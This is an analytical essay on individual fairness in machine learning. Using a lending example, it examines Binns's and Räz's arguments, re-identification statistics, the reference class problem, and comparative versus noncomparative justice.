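Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to capture who is really similar for the task, so they would presumably not accept the discrete metric for lending. Under that metric, two applicants with the same finances and history are as different as two applicants can be, and it's hard to imagine anyone defending that in public. Räz accepts that the moral content is meant to come from the choice of metric, but he claims that the fairness condition is nearly empty unless somebody puts substantive restrictions on that choice.

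This is a problem for his reply to Binns. If the lender may use the discrete metric, individual fairness is compatible with individualised justice only because it is compatible with everything. If the lender has to use a metric that tracks relevant differences, only something like the hospital stay separates Ana from Ben, and unique identifiers don't.

The second option gives a better version of Räz's argument. Suppose the lender records everything that matters to anyone's application, and its metric gives each fact a sensible weight. There is then a good reason for the distance between Ana and Ben, and the lender has to treat people alike only if they are alike in every relevant way. That would properly answer the complaint about sameness, but someone has to decide which facts matter.

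Eva doubts that there is a principled way to decide which features make two people similar for a given purpose. His example is an algorithm that predicts whether people will like the next James Bond film. An obvious answer is to weight each feature by how well it predicts the result. This would give no weight to the fingerprints, which presumably predict nothing about repayment, and some weight to hospital stays.

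Eva has two objections to this approach. First, a second algorithm would have to find the predictive features, and it should be fair too. Checking it for individual fairness would require another metric, and so on without end. Second, several models can be equally accurate while relying on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. One model of repayment might use hospital stays and another gaps in employment. Ana and Ben could be far apart under one model and close together under the other. Olson and colleagues make the related point that turning judgements of similarity into a distance is an ill-posed mathematical problem "without further context".

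Eva also discusses an objection by the philosopher Will Fleisher that any metric depends on earlier moral judgements about which features may fairly count. A feature's predictive power alone can't settle whether it may count. In Finland, gender predicted payment defaults, but the tribunal still held that lenders may not use it.

Eva may be asking for too much, though, in wanting a general procedure that yields the right metric for every prediction task. A lender can have a good reason to take Ana's hospital stay into account without such a procedure, just as a judge can recognise a good excuse without a complete theory of excuses. But Eva's argument does count against Räz's route to individualised justice. Adding features gives the lender more facts to choose from, but the lender still has to choose among them on grounds that the fairness condition doesn't supply.

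### How much weight should identity get?

Räz anticipates the objection that his result is a quirk of the discrete metric. He replies that what matters is how much weight a metric puts on the features that distinguish individuals, and that this weight can vary by degrees. He gives no example, but it's easy to construct one.

Let r(p, q) be the distance between two applicants on the features that matter for a loan, from 0 to 1. Let w be the weight that the metric gives to simply being a different person, also from 0 to 1. For any two different people, define

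d(p, q) = w + (1 − w) × r(p, q).

For Ana and Ben, whose records match on income and missed payments, r is 0, so their approval probabilities can differ by at most w. Cara was at distance 0.1 from Ana. If Ana gets 0.60, the lender's options are as follows:

| Weight on identity, w | Ben's permitted probability | Largest gap between Ana and Cara |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | exactly 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.19 |
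| 0.5 | 0.10 to 1 | 0.55 |
| 1 | anything | 0.60 (if Cara gets 0) |

At w = 0 the lender must treat Ana and Ben equally, and at w = 1 the metric is the discrete one. In between, applicants who share a record must all fall within a band of width w, but the lender can place them anywhere within it for any reason or none.

The lender could instead put the weight on the hospital stay. In the earlier figures, Ana's estimated chance of repaying was 0.90 once the lender recorded hospital stays, and Ben's was 0.525. To use those numbers as approval probabilities, the lender needs a distance of at least 0.375 between Ana and Ben. Giving hospital stays a weight of 0.375 would provide that distance, and two applicants who had both been in hospital would still be at distance 0 if they were otherwise alike. If the lender gives that weight to identity instead, it can also set those two applicants' approval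 probabilities 0.375 apart, and neither could use the metric to object.

One reason to give identity a little weight is that no form records everything. A loan officer who talks to Ana and Ben may find a difference that the lender never thought to ask about. A weight of 0.1 lets the officer treat them somewhat differently because of it, but it allows the same difference in treatment when the officer just likes Ana better.

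A small weight also doesn't help an officer who makes firm decisions. Individual assessment usually ends in a yes or a no, and if the officer approves Ana and refuses Ben, the gap between their outcomes is 1, so the distance between them has to be 1 as well. A metric that permits every pattern of firm decisions a conscientious officer might reach therefore has to put every pair of applicants at distance 1, which makes it the discrete metric. With any other metric, the officer will sometimes have to replace a considered decision with a lottery, or give two people the same answer after concluding that they deserve different ones.

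### Using true outcomes instead of a metric

Since nobody knows the right metric, Räz also tries defining similarity by what actually happens, and calls the result absolute individual fairness. It requires that two people with the same distribution of true outcomes get the same distribution of predictions. For a loan, the true outcome is whether the applicant would repay, so the distribution is their chance of repaying.

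Suppose Ana's chance is 0.90, and so is that of Dev, another applicant with a lower income but no missed payments. The lender has to give them the same approval probability. If Dev's chance were 0.89, the lender could give him any probability, because the condition only covers exact ties. Räz shows that this is a special case of individual fairness, with distance 0 between people whose true chances match and 1 otherwise. He also proves that a predictor satisfies the condition exactly when it never gives different predictions to people with the same true chance. It may give people with different chances the same prediction, so a constant predictor passes again.

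The condition does rule out some predictors when ties are common. For example, the postcode predictor fails it if two people with the same chance of repaying live in postcodes with different averages.

However, rich features usually make ties rarer. If the lender uses only income and missed payments, many applicants have the same record and therefore the same chance. If it adds hospital stays, savings, employment history and a hundred other things, almost everyone's chance will differ at least slightly from everyone else's. The condition then applies to hardly any applicants, so nearly every predictor satisfies it.

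Räz reaches this conclusion through the Pitman-Koopman-Darmois theorem, a result about sufficient statistics. These are summaries of data that keep everything relevant to some question. He says that outside a class of distributions called the exponential family, even the most compact such summary of people's features will be nearly as detailed as the features themselves. So if the features single people out, the summary will too. Statisticians normally state the theorem for growing samples of independent observations, and Räz doesn't explain how it carries over to the features of one person. But the argument from rare ties seems enough to support his conclusion without the theorem.

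There are at least two exceptions. If the lender adds only a fingerprint, and fingerprints have nothing to do with repayment, Ana and Ben remain equally likely to repay and the lender must still treat them alike. Identifiers of this kind don't make the sorting by true outcomes very fine, though Räz says unique identifiers will. Absolute individual fairness handles such identifiers better than the discrete metric does.

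The other exception is a record so rich that it determines whether the applicant will repay. Everyone's chance of repaying is then either 0 or 1, which leaves two groups, those who would repay and those who wouldn't. The lender has to treat applicants alike within each group, so more information would make the condition much stricter.

In practice the lender doesn't know anyone's true chance. It has to estimate Ana's from earlier borrowers, so a lender that tries to apply the condition still judges her by what other people did.

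### Leibniz fairness

The 2022 preprint ends with a more radical idea, which Räz left out of the published version. He asks how we would make fair predictions with unlimited resources. He suggests that, for a finite set of people, we would go through them and settle the full distribution of predictions for each person. We could consider their individual features, group memberships and merit, and draw on moral intuitions, ethical principles and empirical knowledge. Räz calls the result Leibniz fair because it would be "the fairest predictor of all possible worlds", an allusion to Leibniz's view that we live in the best of all possible worlds.

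Nobody could gerrymander such a predictor, because every probability in it is already fixed. If it violates some measure of group fairness, somebody considered the trade-off and chose it. Räz compares the predictor to a one-time pad, an encryption method that uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses the key. A one-time pad is unbreakable but too cumbersome for most purposes.

Räz acknowledges that Leibniz fairness isn't a formal test that somebody could run on a lender's predictor, and that it gives no guidance about new applicants. When one arrives, the lender has to start again with the larger set, because the newcomer may change what seems fair for the others. Räz offers Leibniz fairness as an ideal for practical measures to approximate. In the published paper he instead makes more modest recommendations, such as preserving the order of scores where order matters and combining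 individual fairness with suitable group measures.

Leibniz fairness is the closest thing in the two versions to what Binns means by individualised justice, since somebody considers each person. But this hardly helps the case against Binns, because the lender wanted a predictor to avoid deciding every application separately, and a Leibniz fair predictor is a list of separate decisions. Leibniz fairness also makes Ana's treatment depend on who else applies, which she might not welcome if she wants to be judged on her own case.

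### Responses to Räz

As of 2026, Binns doesn't appear to have published a reply, and other researchers have paid little attention to this part of the paper. Eva criticises individual fairness at length without citing Räz. Ben-David and colleagues cite him only for the finding that individual fairness can be gerrymandered.

Their own framework suggests a further objection to his reply. They argue that fairness is always comparative, so if there is only one feature vector, and hence nobody different to compare, any decision rule counts as fair. Whether a decision about a single person is correct is a question of noncomparative justice, which concerns whether people get what they are due, regardless of what others get.

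Suppose Ana is the only applicant. The lender has her DNA, her fingerprints and her letter from the hospital, and it refuses her without looking at any of it. The decision can't violate individual fairness because there is no second applicant to compare her with, and recording more about Ana wouldn't change that. She could still complain that the lender never considered her case.

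## If no two people share the same data, does a model still generalise?

Räz's argument depends on records that can tell any two people apart. Twenty or so ordinary questions can give nearly every loan applicant a unique record, without DNA or fingerprints. A model trained on data in which no two people share a record still has to generalise, because it must produce an answer for the next applicant, whose record is probably new too.

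### How quickly records become unique

Suppose 10,000 applicants each answer a list of yes/no questions, such as whether they rent their home. Half of them say yes to each question, and knowing one answer doesn't help predict another. Each extra question doubles the number of possible records.

If a record has probability p, the chance that none of the other n − 1 applicants has it is (1 − p)^(n − 1). Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, apply this formula to real populations, where some records are much more common than others. In the simple case here, all records are equally likely:

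| Questions | Possible records | Applicants alone in their record | Chance that a new applicant matches somebody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | less than 0.01% | more than 99.99% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 99% | 1% |
| 33 | 8,589,934,592 | more than 99.99% | about 1 in 860,000 |

With 10 questions, about ten applicants share each record on average and almost nobody has a unique one, whereas with 20 questions almost everybody does. With 33 questions there are more possible records than people on Earth, but that doesn't guarantee everybody a unique record. If 8.2 billion people answered at random, many records would be empty and others would be shared by several people. By the same formula, fewer than 40% of people would have a unique record.

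Real answers are rarely split so evenly. Suppose each of the 20 questions gets a yes from only 10% of applicants. There are still about a million possible records, but 12% of applicants say no to everything and share one record, and only about 15% have a record to themselves. Correlation between the answers also makes more applicants share records. In the extreme case, ten of the questions repeat the other ten in different words, and only 1,024 records are possible.

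### Evidence from real data

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used summaries of the 1990 US census to estimate that 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million) had a unique combination of ZIP code (the US postcode), gender and date of birth. The figure fell to 53% when ZIP code was replaced with town or city, and to 18% with county. The voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, illustrates why the figures are so high. It had only 54,805 voters, but its five ZIP codes, two genders and about a hundred years of birth dates allowed 365,000 combinations.

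Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, redid the calculation and got only 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle didn't have enough detail about Sweeney's methods to explain the difference between their results. When Golle used the year of birth instead of the full date, the figure for 2000 fell to 0.2%. So nearly all of the uniqueness comes from the day and month of birth, which are presumably irrelevant to whether somebody will repay a loan.

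Records of where people go are even more distinctive. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of location data for 1.5 million people, with each position recorded by the hour and the nearest phone antenna. Four of these points were enough to single out 95% of the people. Some critics objected that such figures are high only because the datasets are small. One of them, El Emam, estimated that about 1% of people would be unique in a dataset of roughly 20 million.

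Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this objection by measuring uniqueness in increasingly large samples from three months of data on a million people. Four points still singled out 98% of the full million. Using a statistical model, they estimated 93% for 60 million people and derived a lower bound of 22%. The model overestimated uniqueness when they replaced each person's real places with random ones, much as the simple calculation does under the assumption that answers are evenly split.

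In the best-known estimate for ordinary personal details, Rocher and colleagues (2019) estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people unique. They apply this figure to Americans in general in the abstract, but to Massachusetts in the results. It comes from a model of how personal details occur together rather than a count, but the model did well where they could check it. In one population of 3 million people, date of birth, area, marital status and gender singled out 78.7%, and the model's estimate was 78.2%.

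They also revisited a case in which Sweeney matched "anonymous" medical records to William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, using ZIP code, date of birth and gender. They estimated that the match had a 77% chance of being correct. If the records had also shown that Weld had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%.

In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) model identification accuracy using the average amount of information in a record and a measure of how heavy the "tail" of rare records is. With 40 bits of information on average, a method could correctly identify 99% of the world's population or only 45%, depending on the tail. The popular rule that 33 bits, equivalent to 33 evenly split questions, are enough to identify anyone on Earth can therefore fail badly for uneven data. They forecast that one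 face-recognition system could correctly identify 62% of people from a single photograph when searching the whole world's population, whereas a method for recognising authors by their writing got much worse beyond 100 to 1,000 people.

But writing can identify people by its content as well as its style. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 Hacker News forum users who had linked their accounts to their real identities, removed the direct identifiers, and had AI agents try to identify them. The agents correctly identified 226. These users were easier to identify than most, but the result suggests that a file containing a few letters from the applicant would often be unique even without a date of birth.

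### What a model does with a new applicant

Suppose the lender has eight earlier borrowers, and Ana applies with an income of 30,000 and two missed payments. No two of these nine people have the same record. The lender could use any of three common kinds of model.

A nearest-neighbour model averages the outcomes of the most similar earlier borrowers, here the closest three. The lender has to decide how to measure closeness, so suppose one missed payment counts as much as 10,000 of income. The closest three are then the borrowers on 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 who each missed three payments. One of them repaid, so Ana's estimated chance of repaying is 0.33.

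A linear model fits a formula to all eight borrowers. The usual method, least squares, gives 0.30, plus 0.02 for every 1,000 of income, minus one sixth for every missed payment. For Ana that comes to 0.57. No earlier borrower appears in the formula, but simple algebra turns it into a weighted sum of those borrowers' outcomes, with weights that depend on how their records relate to Ana's.

A decision tree divides the borrowers by the criteria that best separate those who repaid from those who didn't. Here the criteria are whether someone earns less than 35,000 and whether they missed more than one payment. Ana's group contains two earlier borrowers, both of whom defaulted, so her estimated chance of repaying is 0.

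The last three columns of this table give the weight of each borrower's outcome in Ana's estimate, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0:

| Income | Missed payments | Repaid? | Nearest three | Linear model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 3 | no | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 30,000 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 30,000 | 3 | no | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
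| 40,000 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 40,000 | 3 | yes | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 3 | yes | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| **Ana's estimate** | | | **0.33** | **0.57** | **0** |

If the borrower on 30,000 with three missed payments had repaid, and nothing about Ana were different, the nearest-neighbour estimate for Ana would rise to 0.67 and the linear one to 0.76. The decision tree would have different questions, which would put Ana in a group where everybody repaid, so its estimate for her would be 1. With thousands of borrowers instead of eight, one stranger's outcome would usually affect Ana's estimate much less, but only because the estimate would depend on more strangers.

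*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) describes how prediction models interpolate between the cases in their training data, on the assumption that outcomes vary in some regular way with the features. A model therefore does not need exact matches. A neural network combines earlier outcomes in a way that is much harder to write down, but training still fits it to them.

### Memorising past outcomes

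The lender could try to avoid interpolation by storing each borrower's outcome under their exact record, then looking up each new applicant's record. This would reproduce all eight past outcomes, but Ana would have no entry. With 20 evenly split questions and 10,000 stored borrowers, about 99% of new applicants would have no entry either.

So the lender needs another rule for people who aren't in the table. It could give them the overall repayment rate, which is 0.75 here. That is a cruder generalisation than any of the three models, since every new applicant would get the same estimate. Alternatively, the lender could copy the outcome of the closest borrower. This rule also gets every past case right, but the borrower closest to Ana is the one on 30,000 with three missed payments, who defaulted, so Ana's estimate would be 0. When the lender uses very detailed records in this way, it generalises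 from one person.

### Which people should count?

The three models used the same eight borrowers but weighted them differently, so they gave Ana 0.33, 0.57 and 0. This is a small example of what philosophers call the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of other cases used to estimate a person's probability, and Ana belongs to many. In the earlier figures, the repayment rate was 60% among borrowers with her record, but 90% among those who had also been in hospital. People of her age or in her line of work would presumably have other rates.

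The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended choosing the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Narrower classes contain fewer people, so their rates are less reliable, and the narrowest class of all contains only Ana, who hasn't repaid or defaulted yet. If two classes lead to different predictions and there is no data on people who belong to both, Reichenbach thought the only remedy was to collect some. When the lender's records make everyone unique, nobody else belongs to all of Ana's classes at once, so collecting more data of the same kind may not help.

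Another idea is to look for a class that is homogeneous, meaning that no further division of it would change the rate. The lender could then stop adding features. But Roth and Tolbert point out in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) that this must hold for every possible way of dividing the data, so no finite amount of data and computation can find such a class or even verify that a given class is homogeneous.

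Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects versions of all the main accounts of probability, including some that treat probability as a degree of belief. Many people think it affects only frequentism, the view that a probability is a rate within some class. Hájek accepts that certain accounts escape the problem, but calls them "no-theory" theories because they don't explain why probability should guide anyone's decisions. For example, a loan officer who may believe whatever they like about Ana doesn't have to choose a reference class. But if the officer settles on 0.2, Ana can reasonably ask why that number should decide whether she gets the loan.

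### Does Ana have a probability of her own?

The choice of class would matter less if Ana had a true chance of repaying that richer features would gradually reveal. Viganò and colleagues point out that we can learn a coin's chance of landing heads from that coin alone, by tossing it a thousand times, but a lender can't make Ana the same loan a thousand times under the same conditions.

Their other example is the probability that a particular 50-year-old will die of cancer within ten years. Nobody else has had the same genes and life, so Viganò and colleagues conclude that we couldn't determine this probability from that person alone, even with complete information about them. In practice, researchers might follow a thousand 50-year-olds for ten years and assign the resulting rate to each member of the group.

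Whether such a probability exists is disputed. In *On Individual Risk* (2017), the statistician Philip Dawid distinguishes two kinds of approach. One starts with group rates and works down to individuals, while the other starts with individual probabilities and checks them against groups. He concludes that individual risk remains elusive on either approach.

Observation can't settle the question. Suppose that in one world, each of 100 borrowers has a 0.60 chance of repaying. In another world, each borrower is certain either to repay or to default, and a lottery with a 0.60 chance of "repay" decided which before they applied. A lender that sees each borrower's outcome once would get the same kind of data in both worlds, even though Ana's true chance of repaying is 0.60 in the first and either 0 or 1 in the second.

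Dwork and other colleagues responded to this difficulty in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2021) by dropping the demand for true individual probabilities. They imagine using a model's probabilities to randomly generate artificial outcomes, and ask whether any test from a specified collection can distinguish these from the real ones. A model that gives everyone 0.60 can pass in both worlds just described. This is a sensible standard for a model, but passing it doesn't make 0.60 a fact about Ana.

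In *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about predictions for many people at once. Suppose one model gives each of 1,000 applicants a 0.57 chance of repaying, and another gives each of them 0.33. If the lender lends to all of them and 400 repay, the first model was too high by 0.17 on average and the second too low by 0.07. The lender can correct both models, then look for another large group on which they disagree. Repeating this can bring the models close together for most people. But the method only works for large groups, and Roth and Tolbert accept that statistical tools can't solve the problem for a single individual. If the two models still disagree about Ana afterwards, the lender can't tell from her one outcome which was right.

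Binns's argument doesn't depend on how this dispute turns out. Even if Ana has a probability of her own, the lender has to estimate it before she has repaid or defaulted, and for a loan like this it would usually use other people's outcomes.

### Richer features and Binns's objection

One of Ana's complaints was that her result depends on what earlier borrowers did. Binns words this slightly too narrowly when he describes people getting a prediction based on earlier people "who shared the same features". In the example with eight borrowers, nobody shared Ana's features, but all three models estimated her chance from people with similar ones, so her complaint still applies.

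The example also counts against Räz's claim that statistical generalisation is impossible when the features are sufficiently rich. Unlike the postcode score, a nearest-neighbour or linear model can use every feature the lender records, and it still generalises.

Richer features can change whom the model compares Ana with. Suppose the lender starts recording hospital stays and finds that the two borrowers who repaid despite three missed payments had both been in hospital, while the other six hadn't. If the lender gives a hospital stay the same weight as 30,000 of income, those two become Ana's closest neighbours, and the borrower on 30,000 with three missed payments is third. Her estimate rises from 0.33 to 0.67. This is probably a fairer comparison, but as before, it helps Ana only because other people who had been in hospital repaid.

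A model can avoid using other people's outcomes by learning from one person's history alone. Viganò and colleagues give the example of an insurer that sets a driver's premium using a model trained only on that driver's past driving. Similarly, a lender could predict Ana's next payment from her own record of 46 payments made on time and two missed. This works best for things that people do often and under steady conditions, so it wouldn't help the lender much with a first mortgage. Such a model also couldn't easily account for the hospital stay, because two missed payments during a single illness are very little evidence of how Ana pays when she is well.

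## Is individual fairness a kind of group fairness?

Because trained models generalise, Binns concludes that individual fairness is "a special case of group fairness". An individually fair model has to give the same answer to everyone who counts as alike, so it treats them as a group. Each group consists of people at distance zero from each other in the metric space. Ana and Ben are in the same group because their records are identical. If the lender's metric ignores a difference of 10 in income, somebody with an income of 30,010 and two missed payments is in that group too.

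The claim that individual fairness is a kind of group fairness could be about models, meaning that they generalise over very small groups. It could also be about the fairness measure, meaning that the inequality D(M(p), M(q)) ≤ d(p, q) is really a group measure. Binns mainly needs the claim about models, which is the less ambitious of the two.

The view is partly right, though. Everyone at Ana's point has a 0.60 chance of approval, so that group's expected approval rate is 60%. The expected rate at Cara's point is 68%. Individual fairness allows these two rates to differ by at most 0.1, the distance between the points, just as statistical parity allows two groups' rates to differ by at most ε. So individual fairness amounts to statistical parity between a very large number of groups, where the metric sets a separate tolerance for each pair.

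### When each group has one member

If every applicant's record is unique and the metric puts any two different records a positive distance apart, each of Binns's groups has one member. The approval rate of Ana's group is then Ana's approval probability, and calling her a group adds nothing. Since Ana is the only applicant at her point, the lender automatically treats everyone there alike, and only comparisons between points still constrain its decisions. Räz's emptiness result implies that under the discrete metric, these comparisons don't constrain the lender either.

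The claim about models still holds, because a model can generalise from people whose records differ from Ana's, as in the example with eight borrowers. It then generalises over larger groups than those at single points.

### Group measures for individuals

Kamishima (2023), in *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness*, connects the two kinds of measure more directly. Statistical parity for gender means that an applicant's gender makes no difference to the probability of approval. Kamishima requires the same thing among people who share all their other features. For every record x,

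P(approval | gender, x) = P(approval | x).

Kamishima calls this individual statistical parity. Ana and Ben have the same record apart from gender, so Ana must have the same chance as Ben. Adding the same condition to other group measures gives individual versions of them, including equalised odds, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates.

Kamishima argues that this condition is compatible with Dwork and colleagues' definition, because in both cases the predictor in effect ignores the sensitive feature. But under Dwork and colleagues' definition, that is true only for some metrics. The college in Binns's example deliberately adjusted its metric for group membership, which Dwork and colleagues allow. Kamishima's condition also doesn't limit the gap between Ana and Cara, whose incomes differ. Kamishima accepts that it is a limitation to treat people as alike only when their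 features match exactly, and suggests a softer version that would hold with high probability among people with nearly the same features.

Unique records cause a worse problem. Suppose the lender approves every man and refuses every woman, and no two applicants share a record. Each record then determines the applicant's gender, so learning the gender adds no information once we know the record. The equation holds for every applicant and the lender passes. Ordinary statistical parity would detect the disparity, since the approval rates are 100% and 0%. Dwork and colleagues' condition would probably detect it too, as long as the metric puts some man close to some woman. So an individual version of a group measure can be much weaker than the original.

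### Base rate tracking

Eva finds a different connection, through a group measure called base rate tracking. A group's base rate is the proportion of its members who have whatever the model is predicting. Base rate tracking requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates.

Suppose 80 of 100 women and 70 of 100 men would repay. The base rates are 0.80 and 0.70, so the average scores should also be 0.10 apart:

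| Women's average score | Men's average score | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | passes |
| 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.18 | fails, gap too large |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | fails, gap too small |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | passes |

Eva splits the requirement in two. The gap in scores must be no greater than the gap in base rates, and no less. The "no greater" half has the same form as the Lipschitz condition, with groups in place of people, average scores in place of individual treatment, and the gap in base rates in place of the similarity metric. The "no less" half likewise matches the inverse Lipschitz condition. Both measures express the idea that a difference in treatment needs a proportionate difference to justify it.

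Eva treats the two measures as different and thinks the group measure is better, because base rates provide a natural way to measure how similar two groups are. Individuals have no meaningful base rates or average scores, and he calls them "essentially atomic" from a statistical point of view.

Applying base rate tracking to groups of one, which Eva doesn't do, illustrates the difficulty. If Ana will repay and Ben will default, their base rates are 1 and 0, so their scores must be 1 and 0, and the lender would need perfect foresight to assign them. Eva's definition also permits expected base rates, but Ana's expected base rate is her chance of repaying, which the lender would normally estimate from other borrowers. The analogy is therefore much less useful when Binns's groups contain only one person.

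Base rate tracking can also miss mistreatment within a group. Suppose a woman with excellent finances should get a score of 0.90 and another woman with poor finances should get 0.20, but the lender swaps their scores. The women's average doesn't change, so base rate tracking doesn't detect the swap. Individual fairness would detect it if the metric puts the first woman close to somebody who got a high score.

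Eva replies that nobody has a suitable metric, and that the swap doesn't wrong women as a group. He adds that if the lender did this to many women, other group measures such as error rates would reveal it. That seems right when there are many swaps, but a single swap among 100 women barely changes the error rates, and the woman who lost out still has a complaint.

### Proving a breach with two people

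Ben-David and colleagues think this kind of complaint separates individual measures from group measures. They say a fairness measure is individual only if a small set of people can always prove a breach.

More exactly, there must be a fixed number k such that whenever a rule is unfair, some set of at most k people in the population is enough to show it. A set is enough only if every rule that treats its members as the original rule does is also unfair, whoever else is in the population and however the rule treats them.

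For the Lipschitz condition, k is 2. If the lender gives Ana 0.60 and Cara 0.80, it breaches the condition, as in the first example. The breach would remain even if the lender changed how it treated every other applicant or attracted new ones.

Now suppose the lender approves 100 of 200 men and 40 of 100 women, which violates statistical parity. If another 20 women apply and the lender approves them all, it has approved 60 of 120 women, and both rates are 50%. The lender now satisfies parity, even though its decisions about the original 300 people haven't changed. Adding people can restore parity for any finite set, so no finite set conclusively proves a breach. Ben-David and colleagues report that equalised odds fails their test too.

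Proving a breach can take more than two people. They suggest another individual measure, which requires the lender to approve anyone whose record lies between those of approved applicants. This makes sense if more of each feature always helps or always hurts. Suppose the lender approves two applicants with incomes of 20,000 and 40,000 who each missed three payments, and a third with an income of 30,000 who missed none. On a graph of income against missed payments, these three form a triangle with Ana inside it. If the lender refuses her, the four of them prove the breach. With n features, n + 2 people are always enough to prove a breach.

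This difference is real, but it doesn't depend on group size. Individual fairness can be written as parity between points, and two people are still enough to compare two groups. Everyone at a point has the same approval probability, so one person's probability is also the group's rate. Approval probabilities vary among women, so one woman's probability doesn't give the rate for women.

The evidence may also be hard to get. Ana and Cara can prove the breach only if they know their probabilities, and a lender that draws lots would normally tell them only the results. Even if their chances were a permissible 0.60 and 0.68, a lender using separate draws would refuse Ana and approve Cara about 27% of the time, compared with 32% at 0.60 and 0.80. Nobody could tell from the two decisions alone which lender they were dealing with. Ana would need either the lender's scores or a large number of decisions,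 and if she relied on the decisions, she would again be arguing from statistics.

None of this refutes Binns's claim about models, because a model can generalise from thousands of earlier borrowers and still breach the condition in a way that two people can prove.

### If everyone is refused

Ben-David and colleagues argue that every fairness measure, individual or group, depends on comparisons, so a rule applied to a single kind of case is never unfair. To explain why, they imagine a university applicant who is rejected, studies somewhere similar and graduates with distinction. They suggest this may show only that the first university made a mistake. The applicant has a stronger claim of unfairness if a friend from the same school got in with lower grades.

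In one example from Ben-David and colleagues, 100 loan applicants are all alike, and the lender approves one and refuses the other 99. Each of the 99 can point to the one who got the loan. The easiest way for the lender to become fair is to refuse that person too, which, as Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge, makes one person worse off and nobody better off.

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) uses a similar case to argue that treating similar people similarly isn't enough for fairness. An admissions system recommends rejecting every applicant to a college. Everybody gets the same treatment, but applicants who could have succeeded there can rightly complain. In Fleisher's other case, the designers of a system that predicts reoffending raise everyone's risk score by the same large amount for no reason. The lender could similarly take 0.30 off every score. Ana would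 fall from 0.60 to 0.30 and Cara from 0.68 to 0.38, but the gap between them would still be 0.08.

Räz points out that rejecting everyone needn't be discrimination, since it doesn't put any group at a relative disadvantage. He calls individual fairness a "relative notion" because it concerns only the relations between individuals.

A defender of individual fairness could say that universal rejection is unjust or mistaken, but not unfair. Fleisher rejects this reply. On John Rawls's influential view, justice is fairness. On many other accounts, fairness requires that people's treatment be justifiable, and universal rejection isn't. Fleisher also thinks that if a rejected applicant called the decision unfair, we wouldn't be tempted to correct them. Even if the reply succeeded, individual fairness would matter less, because it would permit clearly wrong decisions.

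Fleisher uses the word "fair" differently from Ben-David and colleagues, and the ordinary word probably covers both uses. Who is right doesn't matter much for Binns's question. If the lender refuses everyone without reading their applications, Ana has a complaint, whatever we call it, and a condition on pairs of people doesn't detect it.

### What one person is due

Ana's complaint concerns noncomparative justice, because it is about what she herself is due. Comparative justice concerns how a decision-maker treats someone relative to others. Another noncomparative example, from *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), is whether a music school's decision respects an applicant's own ability to succeed on the violin.

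The distinction also applies to discrimination. *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice*, a reply to the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, describes her view that courts and scholars have used both conceptions. In the Finnish credit case, the man could make the comparative complaint that a woman in his position would have got the credit. He could also complain that the company never looked at his finances, which he could do even if it had treated every woman the same way.

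In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), Fazelpour and Lipton argue that virtually all the ideals in algorithmic fairness are comparative, and so do not capture non-comparative injustices. They imagine a judge who denies parole to every defendant, whatever the details of the case. Some defendants who should have been released stay in prison. The judge also violates their right to due process by ignoring what is legally relevant.

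These are separate wrongs, and individualised justice mainly concerns the failure to consider each case. Suppose the lender refuses everyone, and Ben would have defaulted. Refusing him may have been the right result, but the lender still didn't assess his case.

Telukunta and Nadendla (2021) propose a noncomparative measure in *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions*. A human auditor decides what outcome each person should get, and the model is fair if its outcome for each person is within some tolerance of the auditor's. They prove that if the auditor treats similar people similarly, a model that is fair by this measure approximately does too. For example, suppose the auditor would give Ana a probability of 0.60 and Cara 0.65, and the lender is always within 0.05 of the auditor. The lender's probabilities can then be at most 0.15 apart,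 which is the auditor's gap plus twice the tolerance.

Telukunta and Nadendla prove that if the auditor treats two similar people very differently, a model close to the auditor will treat them differently too. They write that the converse also holds for individual fairness, but the full converse, that an individually fair model must be close to a fair auditor, is false. A lender that refuses everyone is individually fair, but if the auditor would give Ana 0.60, the lender is 0.60 away from the auditor.

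Their measure would therefore catch universal refusal if the auditor is good. It still wouldn't guarantee individualised justice, because their auditor judges the same features the model uses. If those are only income and missed payments, the auditor has to give Ana and Ben the same outcome, regardless of Ana's letter from the hospital.

Barbara Kiviat's 2023 article in *Sociological Theory*, *The Moral Affordances of Construing People as Cases*, which Kiviat discussed for Sage Sociology (2023), connects this issue with how data represents people. Its subtitle is about how algorithms and their data "obscure narrative and noncomparative justice". Ana's record, for example, contains only the number of missed payments, which makes it easy to compare her with Ben but leaves out the story of her illness.

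### A separate reason for Binns's conclusion

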